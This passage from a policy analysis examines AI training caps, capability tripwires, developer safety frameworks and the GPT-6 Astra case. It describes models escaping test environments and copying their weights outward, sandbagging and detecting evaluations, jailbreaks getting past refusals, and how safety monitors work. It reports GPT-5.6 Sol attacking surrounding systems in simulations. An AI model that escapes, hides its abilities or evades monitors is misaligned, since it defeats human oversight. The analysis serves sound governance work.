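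*Keep the Future Human* would let its agency lower the limit whenever better algorithms made this necessary, but raise it only if that were safe and advisable, with provable safety guarantees as the suggested standard. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower MAGIC's threshold over time. Neither proposal specifies a voting rule, so it is unclear how either agency would avoid a deadlock.

Adding members to the Council would make deadlock more likely. If each member had a 90% chance of approving a given change, independently of the others, two members would both approve it 81% of the time, and five would all approve it only 59% of the time. This is one reason the drafters want few members.

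### Reviews, amendments and withdrawal

The CTB's tests of licensed models under Article XIII could reveal progress that training FLOP doesn't measure. For example, a new prompting method might make an old model much better at a dangerous task without further training. CTB staff would run the tests, and member governments might receive a summary.

Larger changes need an amendment. Any member state can recommend one, but the Council need not adopt it. The Council would invite all member states to a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues think this interval might be too long, which makes the Director-General's emergency powers more important.

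The agreement has no end date, but that does not guarantee it will last. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which also had no end date, in 2019, citing Russian violations. Under Article XV, a state can withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must move its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

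A small state that withdrew might give up its chips, but it is unclear who could force the United States or China to do so. Either would still sit on the Council during the notice period, and the draft has no rule to stop it from voting on where its own chips should go. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger safeguards that the draft does not include: the two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, require new chips to get regular approval from several states, or keep important facilities in third countries that could seize them. These measures would have to be in place before a crisis, since a government planning to leave would have little reason to accept them.

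### Adopting the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues divide the gradual route to their agreement into six stages, and call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would first make joint promises about the use of AI, then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. The reports would cover the systems' capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but not weights or algorithms. In the third stage, the two countries would negotiate the training cap and research restrictions while testing ways to verify how chips are used. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage.

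In the fifth stage, "Solving for ASI", the world would work on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence might cause. The sixth and last, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", is a single line about applying the solutions and keeping the safety institutions. The MIRI ban is therefore meant to be temporary, unlike the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

The scenario has no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next. Moving slowly would give the two governments time to build trust and try out inspections, but Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread and makes verification harder. They see the same problem with phasing in the chip limits. Starting with data centres of more than 100,000 chips and moving to smaller ones weeks later would suit the inspectors' capacity but give states more opportunity to hide chips.

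## Tripwires inside the licensed zone

A licence for a training run depends on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. That forecast may be wrong, especially as better methods allow more capable models under the same cap. The hybrid regime uses tripwires to deal with such surprises, but they work only as well as the tests that detect dangerous abilities.

### What a tripwire must specify

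Suppose a law orders a halt to training if a model "can copy itself to outside computers". Two inspectors could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had broken the rule. To prevent that, the drafters would have to settle six matters:

- the capability, since copying itself could mean sending its weights to a server that an accomplice has prepared, or renting a server, paying for it and starting up there without help
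- the test, including which tools the model has and how many attempts it gets
- the result that counts, which could be one success in a hundred attempts, or completing most of the steps
- the tester, who might be the developer, a government inspector or an independent organisation
- the timing, which could be once before release, at set points during training, or continuously
- the response, including who must stop, how quickly, and what has to happen before work resumes

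If the law doesn't settle what ends a halt, the developer and the regulator will argue about it while an expensive cluster stands idle.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring rule that covers most of this list. When OpenAI's stronger models use tools during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or testing, detectors inspect their internal activity at every token. Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. But OpenAI runs it alone, and the rule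 takes effect only once a model has started to misbehave, whereas a capability tripwire is supposed to act earlier.

### ControlAI's four prohibitions

The four prohibitions in ControlAI's scheme are its closest equivalent to tripwires, and they bind even developers who need no licence. ControlAI presents them as the "unacceptable risk thresholds" that governments promised in Seoul to identify. A developer that broke one could lose its licences and its systems, and face prosecution. An AI Safety Board, informed by a Scientific Advisory Group, would define the key thresholds and could order a shutdown.

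| Prohibited | Kind of rule | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks | Capability, without an agreed test | Scores on many separate tasks |
| Systems without a safety case | Duty on the developer | Whether the argument exists and holds up |
| Escape from the set environment | Capability, plus a design rule about access | Attempts to break out of a test environment, and the networks a system can reach |
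| AIs improving other AIs | Rule about use | Records of how the developer used AI in its research |

The rule on escape comes closest to a measurable tripwire. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company already runs a test in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries, or contact agents that they should not be able to reach. But a model that fails to get past a well-built barrier may get past a poorly built one, so a regulator would need a standard test environment. The rule also covers access that the developer has authorised, if the regulator considers its extent "unsafe by design", so an office assistant with permission to read email and browse the web might break it without escaping from anything.

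A developer breaks the rule on safety cases by lacking a good argument that its model is safe, even if the model is harmless. The rule therefore works as a default prohibition, and test results are part of the evidence for lifting it.

The rule on AIs improving AIs applies to what developers do with a system. A developer who asked a weak chatbot to speed up some training code might break it, while a company that owned a model able to replace its whole research team would comply as long as nobody used it that way. A critic of *A Narrow Path* thought a mild version of this rule would be too weak to help and a strict one would disrupt current practice. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its use of AI was already accelerating its research. A measurable version of the rule would limit how much AI speeds up research, as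 OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies try to do.

ControlAI also lists unauthorised replication among the abilities its regulator should prohibit, but none of the four detailed rules mentions it. A model that copied itself to an outside server would break the rule on escape, while one that made extra copies inside its developer's data centre might not.

### Developers' own thresholds in late 2026

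The leading companies have used voluntary tripwires for several years. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The table lists one threshold from each company.

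| | OpenAI: Critical level, cybersecurity | Anthropic: automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out a novel attack from a general goal | Doubling the pace of AI progress, or replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost |
| Test | Automated tests, then deeper studies if needed | No fixed test |
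| Result that counts | Preset scores, weighed with other evidence | A doubling that Anthropic observes or expects |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Anthropic, with outside review of its reports |
| Timing | Before major releases, and sometimes during development | Reports every three to six months |
| Response | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | More security research, monitoring, alignment tests and reporting |

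OpenAI's halt lasts only until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework separately requires those safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. OpenAI doesn't have to remove the ability that triggered the halt or get anyone's permission to continue, so it can sell a model that has crossed its highest threshold, and has done so. GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model in September 2026. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the smaller Terra, also rated Critical, went on general release in October at half the price of its predecessor, with the protections built for Astra.

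The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. A law that applied to both companies would remove the reason for this exception.

OpenAI's choice of thresholds has also drawn criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one "extremely high". A model crossed that Critical threshold less than seventeen months after OpenAI published it, so drafters may need a working response quite soon even for a threshold that seems remote when they choose it.

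### What Anthropic changed about pausing

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which then influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

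Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds some commitments that apply only if competitors make them too. Firstpost reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth much.

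Anthropic's reasoning supports compulsory tripwires even though it weakens voluntary ones. A halt that binds every developer doesn't give the lead to the least careful one, and Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he proposes laws on testing and on the pace of development.

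Companies still decide for themselves when to pause. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety incident, or suspicion of one, prompted the delay. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and complained that this hurt its competitive position. Neither company had to satisfy an outside body before resuming work.

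### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

It can be hard to tell when a developer has crossed a threshold. To apply its threshold for automated research, for example, Anthropic must compare its actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe. It must then judge how much of the difference came from AI rather than from extra staff and chips.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the unredacted version. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. No estimation method is accurate enough to distinguish that from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

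On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and didn't claim that any current model had passed. Eight days earlier, it had acknowledged noticing a past significant acceleration only afterwards. Benchmark results lag because by the time a new model shows faster progress, the research behind that model is over. Acting on expectations avoids that delay, but outsiders can't check the decision because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts as confidential.

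The response includes ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic alignment tests, but no halt. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to stop progress before any system can automate AI research, so for them an acceleration of this kind would come too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is more permissive than Anthropic's threshold, although the two companies measure from different baselines. It requires either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up over 2024 that lasts several months.

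### A treaty in which evaluations decide

Scholefield, Martin and Barten, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), propose a treaty that relies much more heavily on tests. Developers above a compute threshold would come under strict oversight, including audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty is conditional, since a training run of any size could continue as long as the auditors were satisfied.

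The conditional treaty would improve on company policies because developers would no longer judge their own models, and a pause would not depend on what competitors did. It would also allow large models that turn out to be harmless, which the MIRI cap would forbid. Its weakness is that it has no cap as a backup if the tests are wrong. If tests missed an ability under the MIRI agreement, whose CTB can also pause runs, the model would still be below the cap, but under the conditional treaty it could be the largest model in the world.

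### Whether tests can bear this weight

Some tests can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. In June, METR described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A regulator could still conclude that such a model can handle a day's work, but could not tell whether its limit is two days or two weeks.

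Models may also notice that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell which of a thousand prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. A model would need this ability to hide what it can do during a test, which is called sandbagging, though recognising a test is different from cheating on it. OpenAI responds to sandbagging by looking for ways to draw out the hidden ability, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. That limit is hard to choose if nobody knows how much the model held back.

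OpenAI now wants developers to agree on a different measure. On 30 November it proposed that they show their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. To cross the first, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Perplexity gives a single number and is difficult to fake by refusing to answer. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The compute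 cap misses the same gains, so a tripwire based on perplexity alone would not cover one of the regime's most important gaps.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If a model breaks into a well-protected system even once under fair conditions, it has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt may be due to a badly worded instruction, a missing tool, too little time or too few attempts rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to get results from it.

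Even in the best case, repeated failures only put an upper limit on a model's success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n, so after 100 failures testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 30 times. After 3,000 failures the limit falls to 0.1%, but the calculation still assumes that the attacker uses the same methods as the testers and that the model was trying to succeed in the tests.

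A regulator can instead act unless the developer shows that the ability is absent. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. Such a rule would let through fewer dangerous models but stop more harmless ones, and more still as models became harder to test. Anthropic has likewise stopped relying on threshold assessments alone, and also writes reports on the risk of sabotage by models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

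### Early warnings and frequent tests

Supporters of tripwires can reply that a regulator doesn't need to measure the danger point exactly if it sets the trigger well below that point and tests often enough that a model is unlikely to get from one to the other unnoticed. OpenAI follows part of this approach by starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Anthropic suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might trigger milder versions of its precautions.

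The necessary margin depends on how far tests understate ability and how quickly ability grows between them. Suppose regulators think that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, tests may understate the horizon by half, and horizons double every four months. With tests every m months, the trigger should be no higher than

40 ÷ (2 × 2^(m/4)) hours.

Testing every four months puts the trigger at 10 hours, and testing monthly raises it to about 17. Even continuous testing can't raise it above 20, because more frequent tests reduce the growth between tests but don't correct understatement. In this example the monthly trigger is just above the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably in May, so a regulator would have to set it lower or find better tasks.

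The drawback of a margin is that every model between the trigger and the danger point is halted or given extra conditions, even though it isn't dangerous. A margin also fails if a model hides more of its ability than regulators allowed for, or if a new method causes a sudden jump in ability. The MIRI agreement's whitelist and cap give some protection against such jumps.

Frequent testing also helps only while someone can still act on the result. A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it when testers discover a new ability, but once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. For such models, the margin has to be wide enough at release to cover every later improvement in how people use and adapt them.

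## When a licensed run under the cap crosses a tripwire

A training run can be small enough to be lawful and still produce a model with a forbidden ability. The company then has a valid licence for work that the tripwire is supposed to stop. The MIRI agreement and ControlAI's scheme handle this case very differently, and both leave much unspecified about what should happen to the model, similar models and the company.

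### The pause order

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, four-fifths of the MIRI cap, on 200 H100s in a declared data centre. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run takes about 47 days. American and Chinese inspectors compare the code with the whitelist and approve the run in writing. On day 23, the CTB asks for a checkpoint and tests it. In three of twenty attempts, the model breaks out of its test environment and copies its weights to a server the testers have set up outside.

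The company has broken no rule. The agreement presumes that a developer is trying to build superintelligence only if its work is unauthorised and exceeds the limits, and this run is approved and below the cap. However, if monitoring reveals worrisome abilities or behaviour, Article IV, paragraph 2(e) still allows the CTB to pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it judges that training can safely proceed.

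The CTB doesn't have to show that the model is superintelligent or that anyone has broken the agreement, so a single escape would probably be enough to justify a pause. But the draft doesn't define "worrisome", so the company could not have known in advance which abilities would stop its run. The draft sets no time limit on the pause, gives the company no hearing, and has no test for when training can resume. A pause could last for years, which for a commercial model would be much the same as losing the licence.

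The order also depends on the CTB finding the ability, but the CTB does not have to monitor licensed runs. If it had not asked for a checkpoint and the company's engineers had seen the escape, Article IV would not have obliged them to report it. The company must disclose its plans and any changes to the training procedure, but not the abilities it discovers in the model. A duty to report such discoveries within a day or so would close this gap with little extra work, since developers already test their own checkpoints.

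Either government could also undo the order, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the CTB's decisions. If the company is American, Washington could cancel the pause. China could not then claim a breach, because the run would still have its approval and no valid order would forbid it. China's inspector had to approve the run before training began, but the draft has no procedure for withdrawing that approval. Leaving the agreement takes twelve months' notice, but the rest of the run takes 24 days. The article that permits sabotage and military strikes applies only to activities that violate the agreement.

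A safer rule would require both governments to agree before lifting a pause. China could abuse this veto to hold up a commercial rival. But it can already refuse to let a run start, so the extra opportunity for abuse is small compared with the risk of letting one government alone approve a model that has just escaped its testers.

### Which other runs should stop

The power to pause a whole class of runs is useful because other companies' runs may be about to produce the same ability. To choose the right class, the CTB has to know what caused the ability. If the cause was a training method on the whitelist, the class should include every run that uses the method, and the CTB could also take the method off the list. If the cause was an unusual amount of data about computer security, the class should include runs with similar data. If the cause was scale alone, the class should include every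 run above about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, the size at which the ability appeared.

After one test the CTB probably won't know which explanation is right. It could pause all three groups for a few weeks and let the harmless runs resume as it learned more. That would delay companies whose models showed nothing alarming, but a narrower pause might let a competitor's model acquire the same ability a week later.

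An order covering small runs would conflict with another part of Article IV, paragraph 3, which allows training below 10²² FLOP without CTB oversight or approval. The company could stop its large run, as ordered, and then fine-tune the checkpoint with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take its 200 chips about 13 hours. Inspectors in the data centre might see this, but it is unclear whether they could forbid it. The pause clause should therefore override paragraph 3 for any further training of the suspect model.

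### Whether the cap falls for everyone

The crossing also suggests that the cap may be too high. A model trained with 4 × 10²³ FLOP has shown a forbidden ability, and the law still allows runs two and a half times that size. The most likely explanation is that methods have improved since the cap took effect. If so, pausing one class of runs deals with the immediate problem, but another company could still plan a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

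Neither proposal automatically lowers the cap when a run crosses a tripwire. According to MIRI's summary, the CTB tests models to update the training thresholds, but a permanent change needs the Council's agreement, and without it the Director-General's emergency order expires after thirty days. ControlAI has its AI Safety Board define thresholds but doesn't specify what should prompt a change.

Lowering the cap automatically would avoid deadlock, but it might be a mistake if the ability came from unusual training data. A medical model of similar size would then lose its licence because another developer had trained on hacking manuals. It would be reasonable to pause similar runs after the first crossing, and to lower the cap after a second crossing in a model with ordinary data, or once the CTB had traced the first to a more efficient method.

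The draft does not specify whether a run already under way keeps the limit under which the inspectors approved it when the Director-General lowers the cap. If the Director-General reduced the cap to 2 × 10²³ FLOP on day 25, the company's run would already be twice the new limit, and Article IV requires governments to halt any run they find above the thresholds. Other companies' runs might also exceed the new limit, even if their models had passed every test.

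### What ControlAI's regulator could do

Under ControlAI's scheme, the run is too small to need a training licence, so no official would have approved the plan or asked for a checkpoint. The data centre would need a compute licence, but that licence doesn't require the operator to test its customers' models. The regulator would probably learn of the escape from the company itself or from an employee.

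The regulator's powers would then be much harsher than the CTB's. Because the model can escape its environment, one of the four prohibited abilities, the regulator could revoke the developer's licences, delete the model and prosecute. The AI Safety Board could also order a shutdown. Unlike the CTB, the regulator would be punishing a breach, because making a model that can escape breaks the rule whatever the developer intended.

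Some of these powers are poorly suited to this case. If the company rents its chips, it may have no licence to lose, and the licence at risk would belong to a data-centre owner who had followed the rules. Deleting the weights would leave the code, the data and the engineers' knowledge, so the company could rebuild the checkpoint in 23 days. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of how the ability arose, which other regulators would need to recognise the ability in the next model.

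Prosecution could discourage the testing on which tripwires depend, because a company that finds the ability may face criminal charges, while one that never looks has nothing to report. ControlAI's summary doesn't distinguish between a developer that reports a crossing immediately and one that hides it and releases the model. A law could reserve prosecution for developers that conceal a crossing, fail to carry out required tests, or continue after an order to stop.

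### The checkpoint and the company

Stopping the run leaves a dangerous checkpoint on the company's servers. The MIRI agreement defines training as a process that changes a model's parameters, so a pause in training does not forbid the company to keep, copy or run the checkpoint. A state may not destroy a defective AI chip without supervision, and the CTB has to arrange a certificate of destruction, but the agreement has no equivalent procedure for weights.

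The CTB will have its own copy of the checkpoint, because it asked for one to test. The unresolved conflict over whether the CTB must pass such a copy to Washington and Beijing now matters more, because the model can break out of a secure environment and an intelligence agency might want it for that reason.

Deleting every copy of the model would be the simplest way to prevent theft, but researchers could no longer study it, and officials might need it to check whether a later model had the same ability. One compromise would be to delete the company's copies and keep one encrypted copy at a guarded site, with the United States and China each holding part of the key. The model could then be used only if both governments agreed.

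The company has lost half a training run and perhaps a product, although it disclosed its plans and used only approved methods. In their paper, Scher and colleagues discuss compensation only for chips. They suggest that the US government could centralise chips through its constitutional power to take private property for public use, which requires compensation. The dispute remedies in Article XI apply to states that have violated the agreement, so they would not help a licensee that had complied.

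There is a case for compensating a developer whose licensed run is stopped at a tripwire. Two governments examined and approved the run, and a company that expects to bear the whole loss has a reason to hide what it finds. But compensation would also encourage risky runs by reducing the developer's possible loss, and a licence could state from the start that a crossing ends it. A claim in American courts would probably depend on when the holder became entitled to keep the licence, so lawmakers would need to settle that in advance. A sensible rule might refund the cost of the run if the developer itself reported the ability that crossed the tripwire, and pay nothing if inspectors found it first. Under the MIRI draft, the money would presumably come from the CTB's budget, which the Council's members fund, so China might help to compensate an American company.

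### When the ability appears after release

Now suppose the tests on day 23 find nothing. The company finishes the model and offers it to the public through its own servers. Three months later, a user discovers a way of prompting it that produces the same escape.

The CTB can pause training runs, and this run is over. Article XIII lets the CTB test the finished model, but the CTB uses the results to revise the limits on future training, compute and research. The same applies to an older model that the company trained by the same method and already sells. The CTB could establish that both models have the forbidden ability and still have no clear power to withdraw either.

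The treaty might reach finished models indirectly. Article II lets the CTB's work extend the list of dangerous AI activities, which could come to include running a named model. Article VII then requires operators to switch off hardware if the CTB can't be sure that they aren't using it for prohibited activities. That could shut down a whole data centre to stop one model, and either power could veto the addition to the list. ControlAI's scheme is clearer because its prohibitions apply to finished systems, and the Safety Board can order the shutdown of a model or of an application built on it.

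In June 2026, when customers were already using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it saw no other way to comply. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and seem to have acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.

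The episode shows that a government can quickly recall a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The government used export controls because it had no agreed threshold, formal test or statute written for the purpose. Transformer calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, and notes that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could do little to meet that condition, since the work had to be done in other people's networks. With a tripwire fixed in advance, the company would at least know what it had to change before customers could return.

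### Why the rules must then cover use

Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, the authorities have to control inference as well as training, both to prevent harmful use and to stop the model from finding algorithms that defeat the limits on chips. Controlling inference is much harder, partly because of how the MIRI agreement verifies the use of chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that are training a large model have to exchange far more data than chips that are running one, so inspectors can connect chips with slow cables that allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. This works as long as every existing model is safe to run. After a crossing, the slow cables would not stop anyone from running the dangerous model on inspected chips.

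To prevent misuse, inspectors would need to know which model a data centre was running and what its users were asking it to do. That could mean reading private conversations, company secrets and military work. AI companies already look for users who are trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough this monitoring is or whether it would stay reliable as models improved. They expect that checking whether uses were permitted would get more expensive as models became more capable, and might become impossible.

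Hardware controls would help with some of this. With the metering proposed in Keep the Future Human, the authority could let permission to run the dangerous model lapse. Chips could also be designed to work only in an approved location and connect only to chips on a list. But these controls have to be in the chips before the run crosses the tripwire.

### When the weights are public

A halt can do least about a model whose weights the developer has published, because neither a pause order nor a shutdown order would remove the copies. Scher and colleagues accept this for models that predate their agreement because they judge that existing models aren't dangerous to run. Regulators can't rely on that judgement for a model that has crossed a tripwire. Scher and colleagues include memory in their limit on undeclared chips to make secret distributed training harder, but people could still run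 very large models privately on a cluster just within the limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold more than a trillion weights at one byte each.

Article IV sets no condition on publishing the weights of a licensed model. The company with the 8 × 10²³ FLOP run could release the weights on the day it finished, and the CTB could then no longer recall the model. Licences should therefore require separate approval for publication. The burden would fall on universities and small firms, which rely on open models because they can study and adapt them freely.

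If a dangerous model became public, the authorities could ask hosting sites to remove it, warn the owners of vulnerable systems and watch large data centres for signs of its use. They could also pause every licensed run that used its output as training data. These steps would reduce the harm somewhat but would not undo the publication.

### GPT-6 Astra, a crossing under voluntary rules

GPT-6 Astra is a real case of a model crossing a threshold its developer had set in advance, though no law required OpenAI to respond. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools.

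The pauses came close together and had more than one cause. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that had not yet moved to more secure systems. Smaller-scale training continued.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes evidence for the Critical rating from tests and expert-led work. The model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led work, it also took control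 of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a web page.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, but judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. It released Astra within days of the announcement, at first allowing only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cyber work and later extending that access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

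OpenAI's tests support part of its case for release. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But 8.5% of the attempts to trick Astra got past its own refusals, so much still depends on the classifiers and monitors around it. OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, produced all these figures, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's own leaders have the final say on release.

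### What a binding rule would have changed

The effect of a law would have depended heavily on which hybrid was in force. The announcements about Astra don't include its training computation, but it almost certainly exceeded the MIRI cap, since OpenAI's much weaker gpt-oss-120B used five times the permitted amount. Under the MIRI agreement, the company could not have trained Astra without an exception, so the tripwire would not have been needed.

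ControlAI's scheme might have allowed the training, but the regulator could have ordered the result destroyed. None of the four prohibitions mentions finding software flaws, but Astra can break out of a protected browser, which is good evidence that it could also escape a badly built test environment. OpenAI found that Astra made no attempt to escape in its simulation, but this would not be a defence, because the relevant prohibition concerns what a system is able to do, not what it tends to do. Deletion would also have had a downside for defenders. OpenAI argues that such models should help them find weaknesses before attackers do, and it was reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers.

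A third hybrid, which is easier to compare with what happened, would have a cap high enough to allow Astra, a tripwire with the same definition as OpenAI's Critical level, and an independent regulator with the power to halt and restart work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the binding rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced a possible crossing and paused work that lacked the new controls | Notice to the regulator, and a halt to all Astra training except approved safety work |
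| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause and kept its largest run on hold | Checks on similar runs at other companies |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | Written approval from the regulator before the restart |
| 1 September | Declared the crossing and judged its own safeguards sufficient | An outside judgement on the safeguards |
| Early September | Released Astra with limits on advanced cyber work | Legal force for those limits, and a power to withdraw the model |

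The main change would have been who could end the halt. OpenAI decided which work was safe enough to continue, when the large run could restart and whether customers could have the model. It also stood to lose money from each delay. The rule would have applied to its competitors too, so stopping would have put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage.

OpenAI, with full access to Astra, needed 25 days to go from suspicion to a firm finding. A regulator might have been slower, since its staff would have known less about the model than the engineers who built it. The rule might also have delayed the first warning. OpenAI made its doubts public within a day, but doing so carried no legal penalty. If the announcement had exposed it to prosecution or the loss of the model, its lawyers would have had reason to wait for more tests. The duty to notify should therefore begin when a company can't rule out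 a crossing, and an early report should protect it from punishment.

No such rule would have undone the crossing, because Astra's weights already existed by 7 August. Halting training would not have protected them from theft or stopped staff from using the model. OpenAI's controls on internal use were therefore an essential part of its response, and the law would have had to require similar controls.

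The law would also have had to deal with Astra's successors. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company was concerned about how well the model stayed within the limits of its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. It released GPT-6.2 Astra almost two months later, after briefly halting the training of its most capable systems until it had cut them off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

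GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical for cybersecurity too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that it is the first model the company has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. Under a binding rule, approval of Astra's safeguards could not simply have carried over to GPT-6.2, because safeguards that contain one model may fail with a more capable one.

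## The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules as a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in general terms, because a chemist can always invent a poison that is on no list. It uses lists and quantities only to decide whom to inspect. AI rules face a similar problem, since a limit on training size can miss a small model with dangerous abilities, and a list of forbidden abilities can miss an ability that nobody has thought of. The Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs it.

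### A ban that depends on purpose

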